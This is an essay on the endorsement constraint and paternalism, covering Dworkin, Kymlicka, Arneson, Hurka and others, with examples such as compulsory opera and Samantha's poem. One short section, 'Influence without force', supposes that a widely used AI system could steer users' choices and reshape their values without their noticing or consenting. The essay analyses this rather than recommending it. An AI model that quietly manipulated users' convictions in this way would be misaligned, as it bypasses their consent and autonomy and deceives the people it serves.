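# The Endorsement Constraint, Paternalism and AI

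## What paternalism is and what the argument claims

The endorsement constraint is the claim in moral and political philosophy that nothing in a person's life makes it better for them unless they endorse it, meaning that they judge it to be valuable. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin and the political philosopher Will Kymlicka developed the idea around 1990, and both used it to argue against governments that try to force citizens into better lives. They argued that such a government would fail even if it were right about what a good life is, because a life that someone sees no value in is not good for that person. Other critics usually object that these governments intrude on private decisions or will probably be mistaken about this.

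### Well-being, objective goods and perfectionism

A life can be admirable without being good for the person who lives it. Richard Arneson (1999), in *Human Flourishing Versus Desire Satisfaction*, imagines a perfectly moral and altruistic life that is a succession of horrible headaches, achieves nothing worthwhile and ends in an agonising early death. Well-being is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. People have well-being in mind when they wish a newborn baby a good life, so they don't mean a life like the one Arneson describes.

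Philosophers disagree about what well-being consists of. Hedonists say it is pleasure, and desire theorists say it is getting what one wants, or what one would want with better information. A third group believes in objective goods, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, which make a life better whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. The endorsement constraint is compatible with that third view. Someone can hold that friendship is objectively good and that it benefits only those who see value in it. The constraint also allows that people can be wrong about what is good for them, because it makes endorsement necessary for a benefit but not sufficient. John Rawls described a person of extraordinary talent whose only desire is to count blades of grass. A defender of the constraint can think this life is wasted even if the person fully endorses it.

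Perfectionism, in its political sense, is the view that states or other powerful bodies may promote some ways of life because those ways are objectively better. The word also has an older use, for theories of the human good itself (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, 2007). Liberals who reject perfectionism usually favour neutrality, the view that the state should set fair rules and leave citizens to work out what a good life is. Perfectionism need not involve force. *Perfectionism and Endorsement Constraint* (Sládeček, 2021) describes a council that pays for running paths and a swimming pool but does nothing for the resident who prefers watching reality shows on the sofa. The council judges one pastime better than the other, but it does not stop the resident from watching television.

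### Paternalism and its kinds

Compulsion changes the picture. The usual starting point for defining paternalism, and the one that Voigt, in *Paternalism and equality*, adopts, comes from Gerald Dworkin, who is no relation of Ronald Dworkin. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) he sets three conditions. A person or institution X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing or omitting Z when:

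1. Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
2. X acts without Y's consent;
3. X acts only because X believes that Z will improve Y's welfare, or in some way promote Y's interests, values or good.

The second condition, acting without consent, includes acting on someone who doesn't know that anything is happening. The first condition, limiting someone's liberty, is the hardest to define. Threats, physical force and lies clearly meet it. But suppose a wife hides her sleeping pills because she fears that her husband may be suicidal. She acts for his good and without his consent, but it is unclear whether she has limited his liberty. Ben-Moshe (2023), in *Internal and External Paternalism*, reads the condition broadly to include spreading misinformation and manipulating someone for their own good.

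Writers divide paternalism in two main ways. One is by how voluntary the person's choice is. On Voigt's account, hiding a friend's cigarettes is soft paternalism if she keeps complaining that she is addicted and cannot quit, because her smoking is not fully voluntary. It is hard paternalism if she smokes willingly, knowing the risks. John Stuart Mill, the Victorian philosopher whose *On Liberty* began the modern debate, accepted soft paternalism toward a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge. Mill thought one may seize him if there is no time to warn him, since he does not want to fall into the river.

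The other division concerns what the interference is for. Means paternalism helps people reach goals they already have, as when a law requires a seat belt for a driver who prefers safety to convenience. Ends paternalism replaces their goals with better ones. A motorcyclist who would rather feel the wind in his hair than be safer has made no mistake about the facts, so a law that makes him wear a helmet for his own good overrules his values. Gerald Dworkin calls these two kinds "weak" and "strong". Robert Young, in *John Stuart Mill, Ronald Dworkin, and Paternalism*, like several others, uses "strong" to mean "hard", but the two divisions are different. In Young's example, a woman hides her partner's money to stop him gambling, although he agrees that gambling is bad for him. This is means paternalism, because she is serving a goal he already has, but it is also hard if he reaches for the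 money deliberately.

### Volitional and critical interests

Ronald Dworkin made a related distinction between volitional and critical interests. A person's volitional interests are in having or achieving whatever he happens to want. His critical interests are in what he ought to want, the achievements and experiences that his life would be worse for not wanting. A rough test is to imagine the want disappearing. A man's life would probably be no worse if he lost interest in winning a pub quiz, but it would be worse if he stopped caring whether he ever saw his children, even if he felt no loss.

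Volitional paternalism uses coercion to get people what they already want, and critical paternalism uses it to give them lives better than the ones they now think good. Wilkinson (2003), in *Against Dworkin's Endorsement Constraint*, compares this distinction to the one between soft and hard paternalism. It seems closer to the distinction between means and ends, because the two kinds differ in whose goals the coercion serves. Ronald Dworkin was prepared to allow some volitional paternalism if it was brief and limited, and he argued mainly against critical paternalism.

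Dworkin granted that people can be wrong about their critical interests, but he denied that others can correct those mistakes by force. If he had thought that a good life was whatever each person took it to be, critical paternalism would have been impossible from the start, and he would have needed no further argument against it.

### The argument in five steps

Kymlicka directs his version at perfectionist states more than at paternalism as such. He wrote that a life goes better only when the person leads it "from the inside", according to their own beliefs about value, and that a policy that tries to bypass or override those beliefs is "self-defeating". The full argument is as follows.

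1. A component improves a person's life only if the person endorses it.
2. Imposing a component on someone against their convictions supplies it without their endorsement.
3. So the imposition does not improve the person's life.
4. Only an improvement in the person's life could justify paternalism.
5. So paternalism of this kind fails by its own standard.

A state might make an adult who thinks opera worthless attend it every week, on the ground that great art enriches a life. If she attends and her opinion does not change, then by step 1 the performances have not benefited her. Since benefiting her was the policy's only purpose, it has no justification left. Each step is open to dispute.

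Most of the debate is about step 1. The philosopher Thomas Hurka distinguished two readings of it. On the strong reading, an activity has no value at all for a person who doesn't endorse it. On the weak reading, it can still have value, but less than it could have had with endorsement. Only the strong reading supports the conclusion, because if unendorsed opera is worth something, enough of it could be worth more than the quiz shows she would have chosen. Ronald Dworkin defended the strong reading, which he called the constitutive view, against an additive view on which endorsement adds to value that is already there. Arneson rejects step 1 outright. He holds that there are facts about what is good for a person and that she may be mistaken about them.

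Step 2 is true when an activity is imposed but may be false ten years later, because the person may have come to endorse it. Compulsory schooling forces children into activities that they see no point in, and Sládeček observes that they often come to appreciate them once they understand the reasons. The reluctant operagoer might likewise come to value opera in her third season. Ronald Dworkin partly allowed for this by accepting paternalism that is brief and limited enough not to constrict choice significantly if the endorsement never comes. He refused to count endorsement that a person gives because someone has damaged their ability to reflect. Wilkinson found a different gap in the argument, which Young takes up. People endorse many things that they cannot combine, so someone who sees real value in both medicine and music, and is drifting towards the lesser of the two, could be forced into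 the better one, which she also endorses.

Steps 1 and 2 yield step 3 only for things that are meant to be good in themselves, because Ronald Dworkin's constraint covers what a component of a life contributes in its own right, not what it leads to. Young's examples of state paternalism include closing beaches during shark alerts. A swimmer may see no value in being kept out of the water, but it may give him forty more years of things he does value. The argument is therefore a strong objection to compulsory opera but only a weak one to rules that keep people alive and solvent.

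Step 4 does not follow from the definition of paternalism as interference for the person's own good, because the reason someone has for interfering can differ from the reason that would justify it. A legislature might pass a helmet law purely to protect riders, even though the cost to public hospitals would have been reason enough. Gerald Dworkin describes a contractualist defence, on which interference is legitimate if people would agree to it given suitable knowledge and motivation. For instance, people who know that anyone can become depressed might all accept brief measures to prevent suicide. But it is hard to see why they would agree unless they expected to be better off, so this defence may not be an exception to step 4. In an argument that Voigt examines, Arneson claims that a ban on paternalism is unfair because it favours good decision-makers over bad ones, and the difference between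 them is largely due to luck in genes and upbringing. That adds a reason for interfering, but it still assumes that bad decision-makers gain from the interference, which the endorsement constraint puts in question. A clearer exception is the perfectionist who wants to make someone a better person even if her life goes no better for her. Steps 1 to 3 do not address that aim. Ronald Dworkin did intend his arguments to apply to perfectionist compulsion too, as Wilkinson notes, but compulsion aimed at excellence rather than well-being needs a separate reply.

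The scope of step 5 remains in doubt. Wilkinson argues that for some important kinds of mistake, the constraint is either not credible or too narrow to rule out as much paternalism as Ronald Dworkin wanted. Even where the conclusion applies, it shows only that a policy brings no benefit, not that it wrongs anyone.

### Mill on knowledge, and the right to be wrong

Two older objections to paternalism are easy to confuse with this one. One is Mill's best-known objection, which is about knowledge. He thought competent adults generally know their own interests better than anyone else does, and especially better than a government, which has to rely on general presumptions that may not fit the individual case. Young replies that people do not always know what is good for them, or act on it when they do. Mill partly conceded this in *Principles of Political Economy*, where he allowed that the generalisation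 has "numerous abatements and exceptions". The objection depends on who is more likely to be right, so it loses force whenever the person interfering is better informed.

The second objection is that paternalism violates a right of autonomy, whatever its consequences. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, separates this claim from the practical complaint that paternalism does more harm than good. On this view, the individual has the right to decide and does not lose it by deciding badly. Ben-Moshe mentions a physician who, during an operation, gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness who had refused it on religious grounds. A believer in personal sovereignty can grant that the patient's religion is false and that the transfusion did her nothing but good, and still hold that the physician wronged her. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (2026) credits Arneson with seeing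 that having authority over one's life is quite separate from making it go well. The grass counter may therefore have every right to spend his life counting grass, even if doing so is not good for him.

Each of the three objections can fail while another still applies. If the officials who send the woman to the opera know for certain that great art enriches lives, Mill's argument from knowledge fails, but the other two objections still stand. If she comes to love opera, the argument from endorsement becomes harder to defend, but she can still say that nobody had the right to send her. If she agreed to the scheme beforehand and remains bored, none of her rights have been violated, but by step 1 she has gained nothing.

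The texts draw these distinctions less clearly. Mill also wrote that a man's own way of laying out his existence is best "because it is his own mode", which is close to the endorsement constraint. Young thinks that Ronald Dworkin's view fits Mill's ideal of individuality well. Young also reads one of Dworkin's supporting arguments as assuming that others cannot know a competent person's interests better than that person does. The five steps do not need that assumption and are stronger without it.

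### Influence without force

Ronald Dworkin and Kymlicka had governments in mind, and governments act largely through law. Step 2 seemed safe because a law can make someone attend the opera but cannot easily make her think the evening worthwhile. An AI system that very many people consult every day can influence their choices without police, through what it recommends, leaves out or argues for. Over time it may also change what they think worth choosing, so that they both get the objective good and endorse it. On Ben-Moshe's broad definition, some of this would be paternalism even without compulsion, and users who never noticed it could not have consented to it. Mill's argument from knowledge protects them less against such a system than against officials, because a system that has talked with someone for months may know a good deal about her particular circumstances. The argument from endorsement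 does not require the system to be ignorant, but it does depend on whether a conviction the system helped produce counts as the user's own.

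## The case that a good must be endorsed to benefit a person

Ronald Dworkin first made this case in "Liberal Community", a 1989 article in the California Law Review, and developed it in "Foundations of Liberal Equality", a Tanner Lecture that appeared in 1990. His book *Sovereign Virtue* (2000) contains both texts, although the political philosopher Matthew Clayton (2000) notes in *The Resources of Liberal Equality* that Dworkin shortened the lecture. The claim stays much the same, but the support for it changes. The article relies on an example and two short arguments, while the lecture offers a theory of what it is to live well, from which the claim is supposed to follow.

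### The misanthrope and the reluctant worshipper

"Liberal Community" answers people who thought a community may use the criminal law to enforce its views about how to live, particularly about sex. They gave the paternalist argument, among others, that the law would improve the lives of the people it restrained. Dworkin considered a man who would have lived as a homosexual but does not, because he fears punishment, and who never comes to think that the life he leads instead is better. A paternalist will say the law has benefited this man if the life he leads really is better. Dworkin thought that whether the law has benefited him also depends on how a person's opinion of his life affects its value. On the additive view, endorsement adds to the value that his friendships and achievements already have, while on the constitutive view they have no value for him unless he endorses them.

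Dworkin imagines a misanthrope whom many people love and who thinks their love is worthless. On the additive view, their love makes his life better, though his life would be better still if he saw any value in being loved. On the constitutive view, their love does not in itself improve his life.

Some invented numbers show why the difference matters for coercion. Suppose that a life among friends is worth 10, a solitary life is worth 6, and endorsing either one adds 2. A recluse who endorses his solitude has a life worth 8. If someone forces him into company he considers worthless, his new life is worth 10 on the additive view, so he has gained, but it is worth 0 on the constitutive view. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* therefore treats coercive paternalism as defensible in principle on the additive view.

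Will Kymlicka used the example of prayer in *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989). A state can force someone to go to church, kneel and say the words, but Kymlicka thought this would not make her life better, even if she is wrong to believe that prayer is a waste of time. Many religious believers would agree with him. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that true religion consists in inward persuasion, which no magistrate can produce by force.

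Both examples are persuasive, but they are favourable cases for the endorsement constraint. A man who despises everyone who loves him hardly has a loving relationship with anybody, and a woman who mouths words to a god she does not believe in is hardly praying. A defender of the additive view could therefore say that the misanthrope and the worshipper never had the good. That would leave open whether other goods, such as knowledge or artistic achievement, also need endorsement.

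Dworkin gave two more general reasons in the article. The first was that the additive view cannot explain why a good life is valuable *for* the person who lives it. If his friendships and achievements count whatever he thinks of them, they may be good things that happen to be in his life, and it is unclear what makes them good for him. The second was that it is implausible that someone could lead a better life against his deepest convictions than at peace with them.

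Neither reason quite establishes the constitutive view. Endorsement would connect a good to a particular person, but so might the fact that he enjoys it or that it develops his talents. Someone can accept the second reason and still hold the additive view if he thinks being at peace with one's convictions is worth a great deal. Dworkin needed to explain why a lack of endorsement should cancel the value of a good and not merely reduce it.

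### Living well as a performance

In the lecture, Dworkin attempts this by comparing two models of a good life. Metapsychology's review of *Dworkin and His Critics*, a collection of essays on his work, defines both. On the impact model, a life is good to the extent that it makes the world better. On the challenge model, a life is valuable in the way a performance is. In Dworkin's formula, living well means responding in the right way to the right challenge. Clayton (2002) examines this formula at length in *Liberal Equality and Ethics*.

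A performance can be poor even when its result is excellent. If someone pushes a man off a ten-metre board and he happens to enter the water without a splash, he has not dived well. Dworkin later made a similar point about a chimpanzee in *Morality and Happiness*, an essay in The New York Review of Books adapted from his 2011 book *Justice for Hedgehogs*. If the animal typed the words of *King Lear* by accident, many people would be desperate to own the pages, but the typing would have no value as a performance. Neither the man nor the chimpanzee was trying to achieve the result. Clayton explains that this is why Dworkin insisted that a person's motives are relevant to how well she lives.

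The argument for the constitutive view is that a life goes well so far as the person responds well to her circumstances. How good a response is depends partly on why she makes it. If a woman kneels in church only to avoid a fine, whatever is valuable about worship plays no part in her reasons. She is responding to the fine and not to that value, so kneeling does not make her life better.

On the impact model, her reasons for kneeling would not matter. If worship is good because of its effects, perhaps because it pleases a god who cares only how many people attend, then her attendance does as much good as anyone else's.

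The misanthrope is harder to fit into this argument, because being loved is not something he does. Dworkin could answer that how someone receives love is part of how he lives, and that the misanthrope responds to it badly. That would explain why he lives less well than he might, but it would not show that the love is worth nothing to him unless performance is the only thing that can make a life better in itself. The argument therefore needs the challenge model to be a complete account of well-being.

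Dworkin supported the challenge model largely by attacking the impact model. He wrote in the 2011 essay that most people have too little effect on the world for that effect to make their lives valuable, and that a large effect may be an accident. On the impact model, a carpenter who hammered nails into a playhouse on the Thames would have had a great life because of the plays that other people put on there. Many people also admire lives of religious devotion, friendship or family without asking what those lives did for the rest of the world.

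These are good reasons for rejecting the impact model, but the challenge model is not the only alternative. The Metapsychology review reports that Arneson, who rejects the endorsement constraint, sees no appeal in the impact model either. A warm afternoon in the garden seems to make a life slightly better, though it is neither a contribution to the world nor much of a performance. Someone who believes in a list of objective goods can reject both models and say that only some goods are achievements.

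### Ethical integrity

What counts as a good response depends on the circumstances. Dworkin's example is a life of chivalry and courtly virtue, which might have been very good in twelfth-century Bohemia but would not be in Brooklyn now. He called a circumstance a limitation if it only makes a good life harder to achieve, and a parameter if it helps define what a good life is for that person. Being human is a parameter, and so are some of a person's capacities and attachments. Dworkin also counted as parameters some conditions that people ought to have, such as a reasonable lifespan and a just share of resources. A life goes worse without them because the person then faces the wrong challenge.

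Clayton notes that justice is only a "soft" parameter for Dworkin, because someone with an unjustly large share can still have a very good life. The Medici financed Michelangelo's great works with money they should not have had, and Dworkin did not think this made Michelangelo's life worthless.

Dworkin was stricter about the fit between a person's life and their convictions, which he called ethical integrity. Someone has it when he lives out of the conviction that his life is an appropriate one "in its central features", and that no other life open to him would be a plainly better response to his situation. This definition allows for regrets about minor matters, and a woman who thinks that teaching and nursing would have suited her equally well can have integrity in either job. It also considers only lives that the person could lead, so a man who would have loved to be an astronaut but never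 had the eyesight for it can still have integrity as a surveyor.

Dworkin thought that integrity can fail without coercion, as when people live mechanically, without any convictions about how to live, or give in to what they happen to want while suspecting that they should live differently. But he thought the failure especially clear when other people make someone live in a way that he regrets and never endorses.

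Dworkin gave integrity priority over the other things that make a life good. If it were only one good among many, a paternalist could admit that forcing a contented fisherman to become a surgeon would deprive the man of his integrity, but argue that the lives he saved and the skill he acquired outweighed the loss. Dworkin ruled this out by holding that a life that never achieves integrity cannot be better for the person than one that does. On Clayton's reading, someone who identifies with a different life he could have led gains nothing from the activities of his actual life, however well he pursues them.

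That result is severe. Suppose a man believes that he should have emigrated at twenty-five and that his life would plainly have been better if he had. He stayed, became a good carpenter and brought up three children whom he adores. By this test he lacks integrity, and it would follow that neither his craft nor his children have made his life any better. On the constitutive view, his children can still have made his life better, because that view applies to one component at a time and he endorses them wholeheartedly. Dworkin seems to have treated the two ideas as parts of one position, but they have different implications for people who value much of what they have and still think that a different life would have been better.

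The priority of integrity also gives no basis for choosing between two lives that both lack it. A man who drinks all day and despises himself for it has no integrity to lose. If his family forces him into a job he also considers worthless, the objection must rest on the constitutive view, on which the job in itself adds nothing to his life because he does not endorse it.

### Two ways of identifying

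Clayton distinguishes two meanings of "identify" in Dworkin's discussion. Identifying *with* one's life means accepting it as the right one, which ethical integrity requires. Identifying can also mean working out for oneself which goals, projects and relationships are worth having. Dworkin called this "the most important part of the challenge people face" in leading a life.

A person can identify with his life without having chosen its central project. A father might decide that his son will be a lawyer, choose his university and find him his first job. At forty, the son might think carefully about his career and conclude that the law is exactly the right life for him. Clayton makes this distinction with one of Dworkin's own cases, a child who is forced to take piano lessons and later accepts that they improved his life.

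The two ideas support different complaints about a government that tries to improve its citizens. If people still reject the life it has imposed, the government has failed to give them something they identify with. If they come to accept it, that complaint no longer applies, but they can still object that someone else did the most important part of their living for them. The second complaint therefore covers more cases. It is also harder to make precise, because people take most of their ideas about how to live from parents, teachers and friends, and if that were enough to spoil a life, hardly anyone would live well.

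The second kind of identification seems best read as a matter of degree. Dworkin's verdict on the piano lessons supports this reading, because he allowed that something could benefit the child even though other people chose it for him. But if working out life's value for oneself is a good that people can have more or less of, a paternalist can ask how much of it a policy takes away and whether the policy's benefits make up for the loss. Clayton makes a similar point about subsidies for worthy activities, which leave every option open and change only what each one costs.

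### Why it is not a desire theory

On Dworkin's view, a person can in effect veto any benefit by failing to value it. The view still differs from desire theory, because approval alone does not make an activity good for someone, as the case of the grass counter showed. In Clayton's illustration of Dworkin's position, playing the piano well might improve a person's life if he accepts its value, while being a couch potato might not, however much he approves of it.

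In the 2011 essay, Dworkin described someone who leads a boring, conventional life without close friendships, challenges or achievements, "marking time to his grave". In Dworkin's opinion, this person has not had a good life, even if he thinks he has and has thoroughly enjoyed it. A desire theorist would struggle to say what had gone wrong, because the man got what he wanted.

Endorsement is also a different attitude from desire, because people often want things they judge to be worthless. A smoker may crave a cigarette but think smoking adds nothing to his life. A simple desire theory counts the cigarette as good for him because he wants it, but Dworkin's view does not, because the smoker doesn't endorse it.

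The philosopher James Griffin started from the idea that what is good for a person is what she would desire if she were fully informed, but he also required that she actually have the desire by the time it is satisfied. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* explains why. A better-informed version of someone might want to study quantum physics although the actual person has no interest in it, and it seems odd to say that she benefits when circumstances push her into a physics degree. Griffin's condition resembles Dworkin's, since both allow a person's present attitude to block a benefit. But for Griffin the thing is good for her because she desires it, or would if she knew more, whereas Dworkin thought that her judgment responds to a value that is already there, and that she can misjudge it.

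The constitutive view, on which nothing benefits a person until she endorses it, avoids circularity if endorsing a good means judging that it is worth having and a fitting part of a life like one's own. It can be true that friendship is worth having and fits a woman's life before she thinks about it, and friendship becomes a benefit to her when she recognises this. If she instead had to judge that her friendships were good for her, her first such judgment would be mistaken, because nothing would be good for her until she judged it to be so.

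Dworkin also separated the constraint from disputes about particular ways of life. Clayton explains that Dworkin distinguished abstract questions in ethics, such as what kind of success a life can have and who is responsible for it, from concrete ones, such as whether a good life must be religious. The challenge model is an answer to the abstract questions. A monk and an atheist could both accept it even if each thought the other was wasting his life. Dworkin did think that some challenges are more valuable than others, such as chess compared with noughts and crosses, so the model does not imply that all lives are equally good.

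By 2000 Dworkin had become more cautious about resting his political theory on the model. Clayton's earlier article reports that in *Sovereign Virtue* he denied that his account of equality depended on it. He said two less controversial principles were enough: that it is equally important, objectively, that each human life goes well, and that each person has a special responsibility for their own life. These principles may be enough for his views about the distribution of wealth, but they do not obviously imply the endorsement constraint, because I can be responsible for my life, in the sense that I should make the decisions about it, and still benefit from something I see no value in.

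### Kymlicka's two conditions

Kymlicka reached a similar position without the challenge model. In *Liberalism, Community and Culture* he started from the claim that people have an essential interest in leading a good life, which is different from leading the life they currently believe to be good, since their beliefs may be mistaken. He argued that this does not favour the paternalist who offers to correct the mistakes, because people can satisfy that interest only if two conditions hold.

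The first is that they lead their lives from the inside, by their own beliefs, which the reluctant worshipper does not do. The second is that they are free to question those beliefs using whatever information, examples and arguments their culture offers. He derived different liberties from each. To live by their beliefs, people need the freedom to do things like practise an unpopular religion or have unorthodox sexual relationships without punishment. To revise their beliefs, they need education, free expression and some knowledge of how other people live.

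The two conditions usually fit together. A person acts on her current beliefs and remains free to change them, and if she does, she will then be living from the inside according to her new beliefs. But someone can satisfy either condition without the other. A villager who has never heard of any religion except his own may live by it with complete conviction and have no way to question it. A well-read woman with every opportunity to reconsider her beliefs may go into banking out of timidity, even though she thinks the career is pointless.

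Sládeček gives an example in which this matters for policy. In some traditional communities, a girl who wants higher education or a profession of her own choosing risks estrangement from her family or expulsion. Some girls will endorse the role their community gives them without being physically coerced. Sládeček thinks the state may still widen their options, point out the merits of other ways of life and press the community to change. He does not extend this to girls who know they could continue their schooling and, after consideration, accept the traditional role, because penalising them would undermine their autonomy. Both groups endorse their lives, so both are living from the inside. Only Kymlicka's second condition explains why the state may do more for the first group.

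The conditions conflict more directly when a person does not want the freedom to revise her beliefs. Suppose a devout woman believes that doubt is a sin and that never doubting is part of a good life. The first condition protects the life she has, while the second gives her an interest she rejects, that of being able to question it. If the endorsement constraint also applied to this freedom, the freedom would be worthless to her until she endorsed it. Kymlicka can reply that the freedom is a safeguard in case she is wrong, and so does not need her endorsement as a component of her life would. A fire escape is similarly useful to people who never think about it. This reply seems right as far as it goes, but it also means that some things can serve her interests against her convictions, provided that their value is instrumental.

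The two conditions have different kinds of support, which is probably the deeper source of the tension. The first is about what a benefit is, since a value that a person rejects cannot make her life better. The second is about how people find out what is valuable, since choosing and comparing help them notice mistakes. If that were the only argument for the second condition, a man born into a closed community whose beliefs happened to be true would lose nothing by never hearing the alternatives, because he already endorses the right answer. Many liberals would say that he is missing something. Dworkin's second kind of identification supplies a reason, because on his view the man has missed the chance to work out life's value for himself, which is part of living well whether or not it changes his conclusions.

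The second condition also gives the paternalist an argument. If people have an essential interest in getting rid of false beliefs about value, someone who can see that a person's belief is false might claim to serve her interest by removing it. Kymlicka has to reply that the method matters. Freedom to question a belief means that the person questions it herself, using arguments and examples she can assess, and a drug that replaced her convictions overnight would bypass that process. But compulsory schooling and a persistent friend fall somewhere between these two cases, and the conditions as he stated them do not settle how much pressure is too much.

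### Authenticity and dignity in *Justice for Hedgehogs*

In *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), Dworkin rebuilt his theory around a distinction between having a good life and living well. A good life depends on how things turn out, which is partly luck. Living well means striving to create a good life within certain constraints that human dignity requires. In the essay drawn from the book, he illustrated the difference with a painter who could have been prosperous and admired but takes his work in an entirely new direction. If the new work turns out worse than his conventional pictures would have been, he has had a less good life than he might have had, but he may still have been right to try.

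Dworkin still uses the language of performance in this version. He wrote that the final value of a life is "adverbial, not adjectival", meaning that it lies in how the person lived, not in a label for the result. He also said that people have a responsibility to live well, but denied that they owe it to themselves. A person who is owed a duty can usually waive it, as a lender can forgive a debt, but people cannot release themselves from the responsibility to live well.

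Dignity has two parts. In *Liberal Equality*, Clayton (2013) describes the first, self-respect, as acting from the conviction that it is important to live one's life well. The second is authenticity, the search for a way to live that "grips you as right for you". An authentic person endorses her goals after serious reflection on their merits. A person does not live well if others choose her projects and relationships for her, or if she never assesses them. Authenticity combines both kinds of identification from the earlier work. It is also a stricter standard than the one in the misanthrope example, because unreflective approval is no longer enough.

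According to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Justice for Hedgehogs*, Dworkin used "self-respect" to mean something like taking one's own life seriously, not the respect that people earn through their achievements. It involves caring how one lives and having some idea of the sort of person one hopes to be. The lazy and the unsuccessful can have it as much as anyone else, although the reviewer doubts that it would survive constant failure.

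Dworkin's change of view weakens the argument against paternalism. In 1989 he claimed that an unendorsed good adds nothing to a person's life. In 2011 he treated dignity and authenticity as conditions of living well, and allowed that someone can have a good life without living well. His example was a Medici prince who gains achievement, cultivation and pleasure through murder and betrayal. If a life can be good despite immorality, perhaps it can also be good despite inauthenticity. A paternalist could then accept that she cannot make people live well and still aim to give them good lives.

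Dworkin could claim that living well has strict priority over having a good life, so that no gain in the goodness of a life makes up for living less well. Hurka (2011), in *Ronald Dworkin, Justice for Hedgehogs*, argues that this is either trivial or false. It is trivial if it means only that a principle for making choices should govern people's choices. If it applies more widely, then the painter who failed should look back with infinitely more satisfaction at his daring than sadness at his inferior pictures, and Hurka thinks he surely should not. The Notre Dame review raises the question of why a good life should not also require dignity. If it did, Dworkin could keep his older and stronger claim about benefit, but would have to say that the prince's life was not good after all.

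The later version is stronger as an objection to taking over other people's decisions. Dworkin called it a kind of usurpation for a government to distribute resources by its own standard of a successful life, because that denies citizens the responsibility to define success for themselves. A person can make this complaint even if the government's standard is correct and she is better off for it. The complaint is therefore closer to the claim that people have a right to run their own lives than to the claim that unendorsed goods do not benefit them.

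Clayton raises a difficulty about using authenticity in this way. Some religious citizens believe that they should learn how to treat other people from scripture or revelation, not by asking what would help human beings to live well. If a state officially justified its laws by Dworkin's theory, these citizens would live under laws whose rationale they reject. Clayton thinks this would deprive them of the chance to affirm their politics as their own, even if Dworkin's account of living well were true.

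## The case that unendorsed goods still benefit a person

An objectivist can agree with Dworkin and Kymlicka that living by one's own convictions matters a great deal, and still think that the misanthrope is better off for being loved. Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, gives loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement and pleasure as examples of goods that benefit people whatever their attitudes toward them. Because the list includes autonomy and pleasure, a life led under compulsion and without enjoyment lacks a good deal. But it can still contain other goods, and on this view they make it better.

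### The strong and weak versions

Hurka distinguished between a strong and a weak version of the constraint in a 1995 article about Kymlicka. The strong version matches Dworkin's constitutive view. The weak version, on which an unendorsed activity keeps some of its value, is a form of the additive view.

Suppose a season of opera would be worth 10 to a woman if she endorsed it and 6 if she did not. The quiz shows she now watches and endorses are worth 4. On the weak version, pushing her from the quiz shows to the opera improves her life by 2, even if she never comes to endorse it. On the strong version, the unendorsed opera is worth 0 to her, so the push makes her life worse by 4. A government that accepted only the weak version would therefore have no reason based on her well-being to stay neutral between opera and quiz shows.

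More generally, let *v* be the value that the better activity keeps without endorsement, and *w* the value of the endorsed activity it replaces. Leaving aside the costs of coercion, the push benefits her whenever *v* is greater than *w*. On the strong version, *v* is zero, so no push towards a good activity can help someone who never endorses it. A defender of the weak version could come close to this conclusion by arguing that very little value survives without endorsement. If the unendorsed opera were worth 3 instead of 6, the push would do harm. But a push would still benefit her if the gap in value between the two activities were large enough, and those are the cases in which perfectionists most want to intervene.

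According to Sládeček, Hurka found the strong version absurd and thought Kymlicka was defending the weak one, which would leave Kymlicka without an argument for neutrality. But Kymlicka's wording suggests he meant the strong version. He denied that any life "goes better by being led from the outside", whereas on the weak version the operagoer's life does go better that way.

Even the strong version does not quite yield neutrality, because some activities may be worse than worthless. Hurka imagined a state that ranks ten activities and forbids only the worst, leaving people to choose among the other nine. If the forbidden activity is worth −3, someone who gives it up for a pastime he considers pointless moves to 0, so he gains without endorsing anything new. Sládeček replies that nobody can legitimately endorse an evil such as making others suffer. That is a good reason to ban evils that have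 victims, but the ban would be for the victims' sake. The reply does not seem to cover something bad only for the person who does it, such as an addiction he has come to celebrate.

This affects Dworkin's original example. Hurka pointed out that people who wanted to ban homosexuality regarded it as an evil, not merely as a lesser good. They were wrong, but the endorsement argument was attractive because it seemed to defeat their case without settling whether homosexuality is bad. If Hurka is right, a liberal also has to show that the forbidden activity isn't bad for people.

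### Samantha's poem

In Arneson's best-known counterexample to the strong version, a woman called Samantha has written an excellent poem but denies that it has any value or that writing it has improved her life. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* explains that her denial rests on "a shallow and silly aesthetic theory" she has accepted without reflection. Arneson thinks the achievement makes her life better anyway. He grants that she would be even better off if she endorsed it, because a well-grounded sense of accomplishment is a considerable good in itself.

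The example is meant to make the veto that the constraint gives people look unreasonable, since they may withhold endorsement for confused reasons or for none. Dworkin already accepted that approval for bad reasons cannot make counting grass worthwhile, so Arneson asks why disapproval for bad reasons should be able to make poetry worthless. It is consistent to hold both views, since endorsement can be necessary for value without being sufficient, but the difference between the two cases needs an explanation.

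Hurka's own examples were Kafka, Wittgenstein and Francis Bacon, who all kept back work that dissatisfied them, some of it extraordinary. These cases are weaker than Samantha's because she thinks there was nothing to achieve. An author who disowns a manuscript because he thinks it falls short of his standards may still endorse writing as worth a lifetime's effort.

Her case is harder to imagine than it looks, however. Writing an excellent poem usually takes hundreds of decisions about which word is better, and it would be hard to make them well while believing that nothing depended on them. Perhaps Samantha cared about the poem while writing it and adopted her theory a year later. Her earlier and later opinions would then conflict, and Wilkinson argues that no interpretation of the constraint gives sensible verdicts when people change their minds. Or perhaps she held the theory all along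 but still chose her words as carefully as other poets do. A defender of the constraint could then say that her practice shows she did see value in the poem, whatever she says about it. This would allow the poem to benefit her, but it would ignore her sincere judgment, which is what Dworkin meant by endorsement.

Samantha also differs from the reluctant worshipper in that nobody made her write the poem. Dworkin can be right that a woman who kneels to avoid a fine is responding to the fine, even if Arneson is right about Samantha. Some goods may depend on a person's motive for pursuing them, and a threat often supplies the wrong motive. The objectivist can accept this for worship and still deny that every good depends on endorsement. The objection to coercion would then be narrower, and someone would have to make it separately for each good.

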